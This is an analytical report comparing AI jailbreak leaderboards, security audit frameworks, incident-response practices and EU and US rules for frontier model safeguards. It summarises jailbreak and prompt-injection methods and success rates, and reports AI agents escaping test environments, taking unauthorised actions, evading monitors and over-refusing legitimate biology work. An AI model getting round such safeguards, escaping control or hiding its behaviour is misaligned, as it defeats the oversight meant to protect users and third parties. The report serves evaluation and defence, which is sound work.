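One excluded method is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it the strongest current jailbreak against the classifiers that providers have deployed. They work at Anthropic, which relies on such classifiers. They found that the method almost always gets past the classifiers and barely reduces the quality of the answers. Claude's clean result on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker with plenty of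 time.

FAR.AI also graded whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier tests on Claude Opus 4 had suggested that disguising a request makes the answers much less accurate, which would give some protection. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that models lose less performance as they improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. So for the strongest models, an answer that looks useful to the grader probably is.

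All the attacks were chat messages sent through the programming interface. The models had no tools and read no outside documents, so the ranking does not cover prompt injection. It also does not cover over-blocking, the blocking of harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every harmful request before the model answered, even those sent without a jailbreak, but a filter that blocked all chemistry questions would score equally well on the chemistry requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark addresses this by pairing each of its more than 1,010 hostile prompts with a harmless one and publishing both scores.

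FAR.AI is a non-profit that describes itself as independent, but the technical report contains no statement about who paid for the work or whether FAR.AI has commercial ties to the four companies. FAR.AI had attacked Anthropic's classifiers before, and it sent all the companies an unredacted draft for factual corrections. Neither action is improper, but a buyer who relies on the ranking should want the funding disclosed.

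### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which covers the same techniques and the same five fields. To meet the standard, a provider must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, and no known or easily found combination of the techniques may reliably get working instructions out of the model. Providers can choose their own safeguards.

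The standard is based on the observation that several companies already stop these attacks with methods they have described publicly. A company whose model fails has therefore not used defenses that were available to it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require their suppliers to meet the standard.

Failing the standard is informative because a single universal jailbreak is enough to prove the weakness. Passing is weaker evidence, because the provider may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, new techniques, or misuse in fields such as fraud. It may also have trained its filters on the 67 techniques without becoming harder to attack in other ways.

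An auditor could not apply this wording without numbers, because whether something is "readily discoverable" depends on how hard the tester looks. If one combination in 1,000 works, a random search of 1,000 may well find none, while a search of 10,000 will almost certainly find some. A provider could therefore pass with one tester and fail with another, unless the standard fixed the size of the search. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is still no agreed way to judge or compare biological safeguards.

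### How long do expert testers need?

Software can find attacks by random search without much human skill. Government testers have measured how long skilled people take to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported in May 2024 that, in the institute's early tests, four unnamed models answered between 98% and 100% of harmful questions under fairly simple attacks.

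AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, its experts needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. That is a real improvement, although a determined attacker can spend seven hours. The comparison covers only two models and one type of misuse, and AISI reports rising times only for certain models and kinds of request.

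The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* confirms that protection still varies across companies. Buyers can make little use of this finding because AISI often withholds the names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymous models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Anonymity may be one of the conditions on which developers give AISI access. AISI tests models before and after release and gives developers its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

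AISI may also have broken one of the two models that resisted FAR.AI's attacks. МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, a Russian repost from August 2026, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that let users find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. A repost is weak evidence, but if accurate, it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because AISI's experts can adjust their attacks and FAR.AI's software did not.

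The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, reached a similar result when it covertly tested the four companies' consumer services, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the services refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but investigators still got usable information from each of them in under 12 hours. They used two of the services to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that its investigators had made too few attempts to compare the four services. But its findings show that persistent people can get past the protections of companies whose models resisted FAR.AI's fixed attacks.

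### Other tests and newer models

The models on FAR.AI's July leaderboard are no longer their makers' newest. A more recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, the security firm that tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection. By December 2026 it covered the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. Its headline figure is the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

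For chemical weapons, this chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. The chance is therefore about two to four times as high for the newer Google model as for OpenAI's, a much smaller difference than FAR.AI found in July. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the tests also measure different things. If 6% of single attempts succeed against a model, it may have no universal jailbreak, or it may have a few that work nearly every time.

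Google leads, however, on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of successful attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. A buyer who used FAR.AI's leaderboard to choose a model for reading customers' emails, which can carry such attacks, could easily have ruled out Google by mistake.

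*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the network company Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations. In the conversations, the attacker rephrased refused requests, built up context or escalated gradually. This raised the attack success rate from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4. Claude models resisted single messages best, but attacks on them succeeded in 11% to 16% of conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate on single messages but the lowest in conversations, so the two methods rank the models differently.

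The table shows the most and least resistant models in these tests, by the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, attacks over several messages | Amazon Nova 2 Lite, about 8% | Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, 88% |
| Gray Swan, human contest of November 2026, per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |
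| Gray Swan, prompt injection within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

More than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts in the November contest, and about a quarter of the entrants broke at least one model. With that many attempts, the difference between 0.3% and 11.4% can't be due to chance.

Some rankings contradict each other. The security company F5 scores the security of leading models every month. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* recently ranked Grok 4.7 with high reasoning third, with a score of 93.31. It is newer than the models FAR.AI broke, so both results could be right. But in mid-2026 F5 Labs gave GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35, well down the leaderboard, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. The two organisations must be measuring different things, which a buyer who saw only one of the rankings would not know.

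Nearly every model fails the strictest tests. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two provisionally passed, so the test does little to help anyone choose between models, but it did show how much the tester's wording matters. When users said they were terrorists, just under 2% of requests got a usable response, compared with 16.9% when they said they were safety researchers.

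Many of these testers have something to sell. Cisco and F5 sell security products, and alarming results help sell them. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also developing 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's Nemotron came last in two of Gray Swan's tests, which is some evidence that the partnership hasn't softened the results. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to back benchmarks, including its own.

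All these tests attacked models, so they do not rank the separate filters that Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell. In adaptive tests, Nasr and colleagues broke Google's Model Armor, but they did not include Microsoft's Prompt Shields or Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. A customer choosing between the three would have to run the same attacks on each, at the strictness settings it plans to use.

Any result also goes out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tracks how models respond to biological requests, reports that scores change from day to day because providers keep altering their safeguards.

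### Spending, capability or policy?

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks explain less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the older Grok 4.3 had ten. But it did no better than Grok 4.3 in any other field, and it did worse overall under random search. Anthropic's small Haiku models scored near the top of F5's leaderboard.

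Reasoning seems to help models resist attacks. Cisco found that turning it on cut the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by more than 40 percentage points, or roughly half. But this can't explain FAR.AI's results, because FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings and first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium.

AISI attributes most of the difference to the effort and resources companies put into building and testing their defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Timm and colleagues agree, and point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had each been improving layered defences for about a year or more. AISI has examined several companies' safeguards closely, so its view deserves weight, but outsiders would need the companies' budgets to check it. The amount of skilled staff time a company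 gives to the problem, and for how long, probably matters more than wealth or computing power. Total wealth certainly does not explain the difference, since Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, given how little Anthropic's latest classifiers need.

FAR.AI's data on individual fields shows where two of the companies directed that effort. The table shows the share of technical requests made without a jailbreak that each provider's interface blocked before the model answered, alongside the attacker's expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

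| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97.2% | None found | 80.6% | None found |
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google and xAI both blocked most of the biological requests at the interface, and biology is the only field where random search found no universal jailbreak for either. A model's general capability is the same in every field, so it can't explain this pattern. More likely, each company decided to guard against biological weapons first. The judge's high miss rate in biology may exaggerate the contrast with other fields.

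Blocking requests at the interface is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. OpenAI's interface blocked only 2.8% of the technical chemical requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no attack was universal in chemistry, so the model's own refusals or later filters must have provided the protection. Grok's interface blocked nearly two fifths of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest field in which to break Grok.

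The companies also differ in what they publish about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an undated forum post about biological risks, says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic outline their safeguards reasonably well and give decent evidence that they work. It criticises Google DeepMind for giving almost no information, and xAI for mentioning "filters" without explaining what they are or how well they perform.

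Some companies may also block less on purpose, because strict safeguards hurt legitimate users. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* suggests that a provider can refuse many requests and still protect poorly. It found significant refusal rates on routine laboratory tasks, while models missed many disguised dangerous requests. LatchBio blames safeguards that react more to a request's wording than to the biology behind it.

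But a deliberately permissive policy is a weak explanation for FAR.AI's results. The researchers picked technical requests with little legitimate use, and in a separate test they asked each model whether the requests were harmful. Grok classed 359 of the 360 as harmful, and Gemini classed all of them as harmful. The jailbreaks therefore got both models to answer requests that they could recognise as harmful.

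## Which shared security standards exist, and what do they leave out?

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard joined many existing frameworks for AI security. OWASP, a software security non-profit, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, publish lists of threats to AI systems. NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publish controls against them. The international body ISO has a standard for how a company manages AI, while the British government, the European body ETSI and China's standards authorities have set baseline requirements. Most of these frameworks mainly cover what a provider does about security and rarely set a level of protection it must reach, so a provider could satisfy them and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

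| Framework | Type | Version and date | What a provider can show with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Threat list | 2025 edition, released November 2024 | It has considered ten common risks |
| MITRE ATLAS | Threat list | Updated continually | It has considered known attack techniques |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Catalogue of security goals | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Its security work follows NIST's priorities |
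| NIST control overlays for AI | Control catalogue | Proposed August 2025 | It has adapted general controls to AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue | 1.1, June 2026 | An auditor found the listed controls in place |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | December 2023 | A certifier found that it manages AI risks systematically |
| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements | January 2025 and January 2026 | It follows basic security practices |
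| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Baseline requirements | In effect since November 2025 | It meets requirements on data, models and content |

### Threat lists

OWASP's list of ten risks starts with prompt injection. It also includes leaks of sensitive information, poisoned training data and "excessive agency", meaning that a model can do more than its job requires. The insurer's developers could use the list to identify excessive agency in their assistant and remove its power to pay claims. Zhou and colleagues still used the 2025 edition for their survey in November 2026.

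MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use and gives each a code, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection and AML.T0034 for running up a victim's computing bill. Two companies that use these codes to report attacks can tell whether they have seen the same technique, which is hard when each company invents its own names.

Neither list contains requirements, so nobody can certify a provider against it. A provider that claims to cover the OWASP Top 10 may have a strong defence against each risk, or only a paragraph about each in a planning document.

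### Control catalogues

A control is a specific measure that an inspector can look for, such as a rule that two people must approve any transfer of model weights. RAND adapted its SL3 controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is adapting the same catalogue through its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, each of which selects and adjusts the controls that matter for one kind of system. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (January 2026) list the overlays among the agency's AI projects.

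The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each area, it gives every goal in the general framework a priority from 1 to 3. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish an initial public draft afterwards. The profile could help a bank decide what to work on first, but it doesn't test whether the bank's defences work.

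The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is closer to something an auditor can use. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released on 22 June, describes the evidence auditors should look for under each control.

### One control, as an auditor would check it

Control AIS-09, on input validation, is the one that should protect the insurer's assistant from a hidden instruction in the plumber's estimate. It requires the provider to validate, filter, modify or block hostile input "according to organisational policies" and the law. The auditor goes through six steps:

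1. Read the provider's written process and check that it covers manipulated wording, unusual token sequences, code, images and other media, and several languages.
2. Confirm that filters against these attacks exist.
3. Check that the provider regularly has a red team attack the model.
4. Check that the provider records the findings and uses them to improve the filters.
5. Look for metrics that track how well the filters work.
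6. Confirm that the provider reassesses and updates the filters periodically.

None of these steps sets a maximum attack success rate. Suppose a provider's red team gets past the filter in 60% of attempts in January. The provider records this, retrains the filter, and measures 40% in June. It now has a written process, a filter, a red team, a record of improvement, a metric and a schedule, so it could pass all six steps. But an attacker who made five independent attempts would still have a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

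Another control, AIS-05, has the auditor check that the provider has "properly mitigated" the findings of its adversarial tests, and A&A-06 has the auditor verify that the provider retests a model after repairing it. A strict auditor could reasonably decide that 40% is not proper mitigation. However, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement, and a different auditor could accept the fall from 60% to 40% as progress. The wording about organisational policies also lets a provider with a permissive policy meet the control with a permissive filter.

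Audits may also be too infrequent to show buyers how models differ. Under control A&A-02, a provider needs an independent assessment at least once a year, which should cover major changes such as a new model architecture. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 two months apart, with very different results in its browser test. An annual audit could easily cover both models without showing the buyer this difference. Control A&A-03 only partly solves the problem, because the provider writes the policy on which model updates trigger a new audit.

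### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports cover

The auditor verifies the yearly assessment using reports such as SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, if the provider has them. An audit against an AI framework may therefore rest partly on older audits of ordinary computer security.

SOC 2 is a type of report defined by the American accountants' institute AICPA. The provider describes its system and its controls, and an independent accountant examines them. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system does its work completely and accurately). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. If 300 people left the company in that time, for example, the accountant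 might pick 25 and check that the company closed each account within a day, as its own rules require.

ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls in the current edition. A certifier then audits the company, normally issues a three-year certificate, and checks the company again every year. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It requires the company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, consider how its AI affects people, and keep improving how it manages AI.

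These audits are useful to an AI provider's customers. A former employee's open account or an unpatched server can expose model weights and customers' conversations, and an accountant who samples user accounts and repair records will find some of these faults. But an audit covers only the systems in its scope, so a report on a chat product may leave out the machines on which the company trains its next model. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to check that a provider's outside audits cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

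Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 requires anyone to measure how a model responds to an attack. A provider can list its guard classifier as a control in a SOC 2 report, and the accountant will check that the classifier was switched on throughout the audit period but doesn't have to find out what share of attacks it stops. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with AI directly, but it too lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

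Most leading AI providers have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Anthropic has SOC 2 Type II reports and an ISO 27001 certificate, and announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The cloud divisions of Google, Microsoft and Amazon have held SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates for years. All three have also obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for some of their AI products, including one for Amazon's Bedrock in November 2024.

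These companies hold the same certificates, but their models are not equally protected, and a buyer who compared only certificates would miss the difference. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Customers can ask for more in their contracts. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners advise organisations to assess a supplier's security practices and keep monitoring them. They also suggest contract terms, such as limits on using customer data for training and a right to audit the supplier. A large bank may be able to negotiate an audit right, but a small developer who accepts a provider's standard terms probably can't.

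### Baseline requirements in Britain, Europe and China

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to retirement. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Under the standard, developers must test a model's security before they release it, and should use independent testers. But the standard sets no score for the model to reach, so a provider can find serious weaknesses, decide to accept them and still meet this requirement.

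China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory. Zhou and colleagues note that China's general rules focus on content, personal information and labels for generated material, and that the standard adds requirements on training data and model security.

The Chinese approach does include pass marks. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, before the standard, set three. At least 90% of a service's answers to questions sampled from a test bank had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevented a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

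A standard can set numerical pass marks for a model's behaviour, but these pass marks are weak evidence of resistance to attack. The provider writes its own test questions, many of which check for politically forbidden content, and the standard doesn't require testing against an attacker who adapts after each refusal. Nasr and colleagues showed with 12 published defences that excellent results on a fixed list may not hold up against a determined attacker.

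### Which security goals do the frameworks cover?

Zhou and colleagues mapped seven groups of frameworks and laws onto six security goals. They rated a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if it addresses the goal only through general management or a related topic. The table gives examples from their analysis.

| Goal | Frameworks with concrete threats or requirements | Weaker coverage |
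|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model confidential | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS | NIST, which deals with it only indirectly |
| Keeping customers' data confidential | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST | ISO/IEC 42001, through general management |
| Making the model follow its rules | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST | ISO/IEC 42001, through general management |
| Delivering the promised model at the agreed price | None | Several, which cover only malicious components |
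| Keeping the service available and its cost under control | OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, Cloud Security Alliance | NIST does not list it |
| Accountability, such as labels on generated content | NIST, the EU's AI Act | Cloud Security Alliance, only indirectly |

The "covered" rating is generous here because a framework can receive it just for naming a threat. OWASP covers prompt injection in this sense, but buyers can't use its list to compare how well assistants resist it.

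The fourth row shows the most serious gap. None of the frameworks requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed their request or how many tokens they should pay for. Several have a section on the supply chain, but it covers harmful components that reach the provider from outside, not a provider or reseller that quietly switches a customer to a cheaper model. The tests of Meta's Llama models at different providers showed that this omission matters in practice.

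The survey examined the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and red-teaming guide, but not its AI Controls Matrix. One control in the matrix, AIS-04, comes closer to filling the gap. Under this control, the auditor verifies that the provider signs its model files, tracks versions and validates the files before deployment. This could catch an accidental swap inside the provider, but customers would still have to trust the provider and its auditor. SOC 2's optional section on processing integrity could in principle cover the accuracy of bills, and perhaps the identity of the model, if the provider chose to include it.

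As a more direct remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest that providers keep logs, which auditors can check, of the model, settings and rules that produced each answer. Customers and regulators could then see the parts that concern them without reading other people's conversations. Attestation could make the logs harder to falsify. Both logs and attestation depend on the provider's cooperation, so a standard requiring them would give customers something they can't build themselves.

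OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance all warn that attackers can make a service use expensive computing time, which the customer may have to pay for, but none of the 50 defences in the survey addresses this. A standard could direct providers to guard against such attacks and specify ordinary measures such as spending limits, but there would be few tested AI-specific defences to recommend.

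There is also little research on how safeguards work together. Auditors using control catalogues check one measure at a time, but a measure that works alone can fail in combination with another. For example, a provider might encrypt its memory with confidential computing but share one store of processed prompts among all customers. Each feature could pass its own inspection, yet response times could still reveal one customer's text to another. Only seven of the 120 studies in the survey cover more than one layer of a service, and none tests how safeguards in different layers combine. Zhou and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim of assurance should state which layers it covers.

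### The ten US practices of October 2026

The frameworks described so far mostly treat AI as something to protect from attackers. After AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, US agencies wrote guidance for cases in which the AI system itself causes the harm. NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models.

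*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, applies to capable agents that exist now. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents on long tasks with little supervision. The title uses the term "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

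The practices follow an incident from preparation to the final report:

- **Prepare (1 and 2).** Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and build ways to stop them quickly. Expect agents to find any mistake in the security settings. Run drills, and bring in independent auditors.
- **Detect (3 and 4).** Monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, and have people attack the monitors to test them.
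- **Respond (5 and 6).** Preserve the evidence, including model weights and the actions that safeguards blocked. Shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.
- **Recover (7).** Rebuild from a verified copy and show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report (8 to 10).** Tell the organisations affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

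National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives more detail on the later stages. It recommends that investigators have people verify the main facts and cross-check them with models from a different family than the one under investigation. For incidents during training, it also advises developers to avoid repairs that teach the model to hide its behaviour better. Ordinary guidance on computer incidents has no equivalent of this advice, because restoring a server from a backup carries no such risk.

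Some of the practices address failures that had already happened. For example, automatic shutdown would have removed most of the delay before OpenAI stopped its research agent in September 2026. However, practice 1 calls only for companies to be able to stop an agent "rapidly", so a company that needs 35 seconds and one that needs an hour could both claim to follow it.

The agencies also leave a common scale for incident severity to future work. Until they produce one, each company sets its own criteria, and two companies could classify the same escape differently. Incident counts from different companies would then be no easier to compare than their attack success rates.

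The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. Under a footnote, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. The definition would therefore exclude a case where hidden text in the plumber's estimate made the insurer's assistant approve a false claim, but could include one where the assistant approved the claim without anyone instructing it to.

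The co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also points out that the listed monitoring layers omit the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but he puts the number at probably more than 80. He says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach.

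Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about access tokens is good. A stolen or misused token can look normal to every monitor inside the AI company, while the organisation that issued it sees an unfamiliar user. The complaint about victims is only partly fair. The practices tell developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, but they don't tell those outsiders how to protect themselves.

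NIST may deal with prompt injection elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to handling computer incidents. NIST is considering one part on cyber attacks that involve AI systems and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also plans to examine what AI companies should log and how they should share evidence, which could eventually give outsiders comparable records of what went wrong.

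National Law Review expects that the ten practices, though voluntary, will be used to judge whether an AI company acted reasonably. If so, insurers and customers may start asking about them well before any law requires them. A buyer would learn from the answers how a provider prepares for an escaped agent, but not what share of jailbreaks its model resists.

### Britain's work towards technical standards

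AISI has worked on the measurement problem more directly. While it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published recommended practices for evaluating safeguards against misuse, along with a template for developers to fill in. AISI said it hoped clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks would drive progress. If all providers reported their tests using such a template, buyers could at least see where the tests differ.

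AISI also belongs to a network of government bodies from ten members, including the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026 and also discussed open questions about testing agents. Governments are therefore still working out how to measure these systems, and would need to settle much of that before agreeing on a pass mark.

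On 12 October 2026, four days before the US agencies published their practices, AISI set out its own plans in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. In a speech on 22 September, the prime minister had committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that some risks now appear during development, before a model reaches any customer. It wants to develop better practices with the companies and its American counterpart, and thinks these could later inform formal technical standards.

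This order of work has advantages. Formal standards bodies usually need years to reach agreement, which suits settled subjects such as access control better than filters that providers retrain every few weeks. Working with developers also gives AISI access to knowledge outsiders lack. But it gives the companies influence over requirements that others may later use to judge them, and it means buyers will wait some time for a standard they can cite in a contract.

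AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and it couldn't do so on its own authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power even to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A company that disliked the results could decline to follow the new practices and stop giving AISI the access it needs to check whether the company follows them.

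## What must providers prove to governments and auditors?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to document their security measures and, in some cases, publish them. The US federal government and Britain rely mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. None of the published rules specifies what share of attacks a model must resist.

| Rule | Who has to show something | To whom | Measured against |
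|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Makers of high-risk systems | National authorities | "Appropriate" cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most advanced general models | The European Commission's AI Office | "Adequate" cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers | The public and the state's emergency office | The company's own framework |
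| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | The public and a state office | The company's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor, every year | The company's own framework |
| US order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Developers of models with strong cyber skills | Federal agencies | A classified benchmark |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 (voluntary) | Six companies | An outside auditor | The company's internal controls |
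| UK testing (voluntary) | Developers that agree to it | AISI | AISI's own tests |

### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems with listed high-risk uses. Hiring is on the list, so these duties would apply to a CV-scoring tool that an applicant could fool with hidden text. They would probably not apply to the insurer's assistant, which deals with home damage such as flooded kitchens, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

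Article 15 requires the maker of a high-risk system to protect it from outsiders who try to change its behaviour or output. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The duty falls on whoever puts the finished system on the market, often a firm that rents its model from another company. Such a firm can add filters and restrict permissions, but it usually can't retrain the model, and it depends on the model provider's account of how the model behaves under attack.

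The protection must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. For hiring and most other listed uses, the maker assesses its own system and needs no outside check before sale. National authorities can ask for the paperwork afterwards and fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until there is a technical standard, such a fine would rest on officials' judgement of what was appropriate. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, so lawmakers evidently expected numerical measures to be developed later.

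These duties were to start in August 2026. In July, an amending law moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their work, but a firm buying a CV-scoring tool can't rely on Article 15 until December 2027.

### The most advanced models in Europe

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests. It must also report serious incidents and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. No standardised protocol for testing jailbreak resistance is generally accepted, so for now each developer picks its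 own. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, is the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way.

A company that signs the code sets its own "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, which is roughly the range of RAND's SL3. But the code doesn't specify how skilled those attackers are, and the goal must cover foreign intelligence services only if the company expects them to attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is available for anyone to download, presumably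 because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

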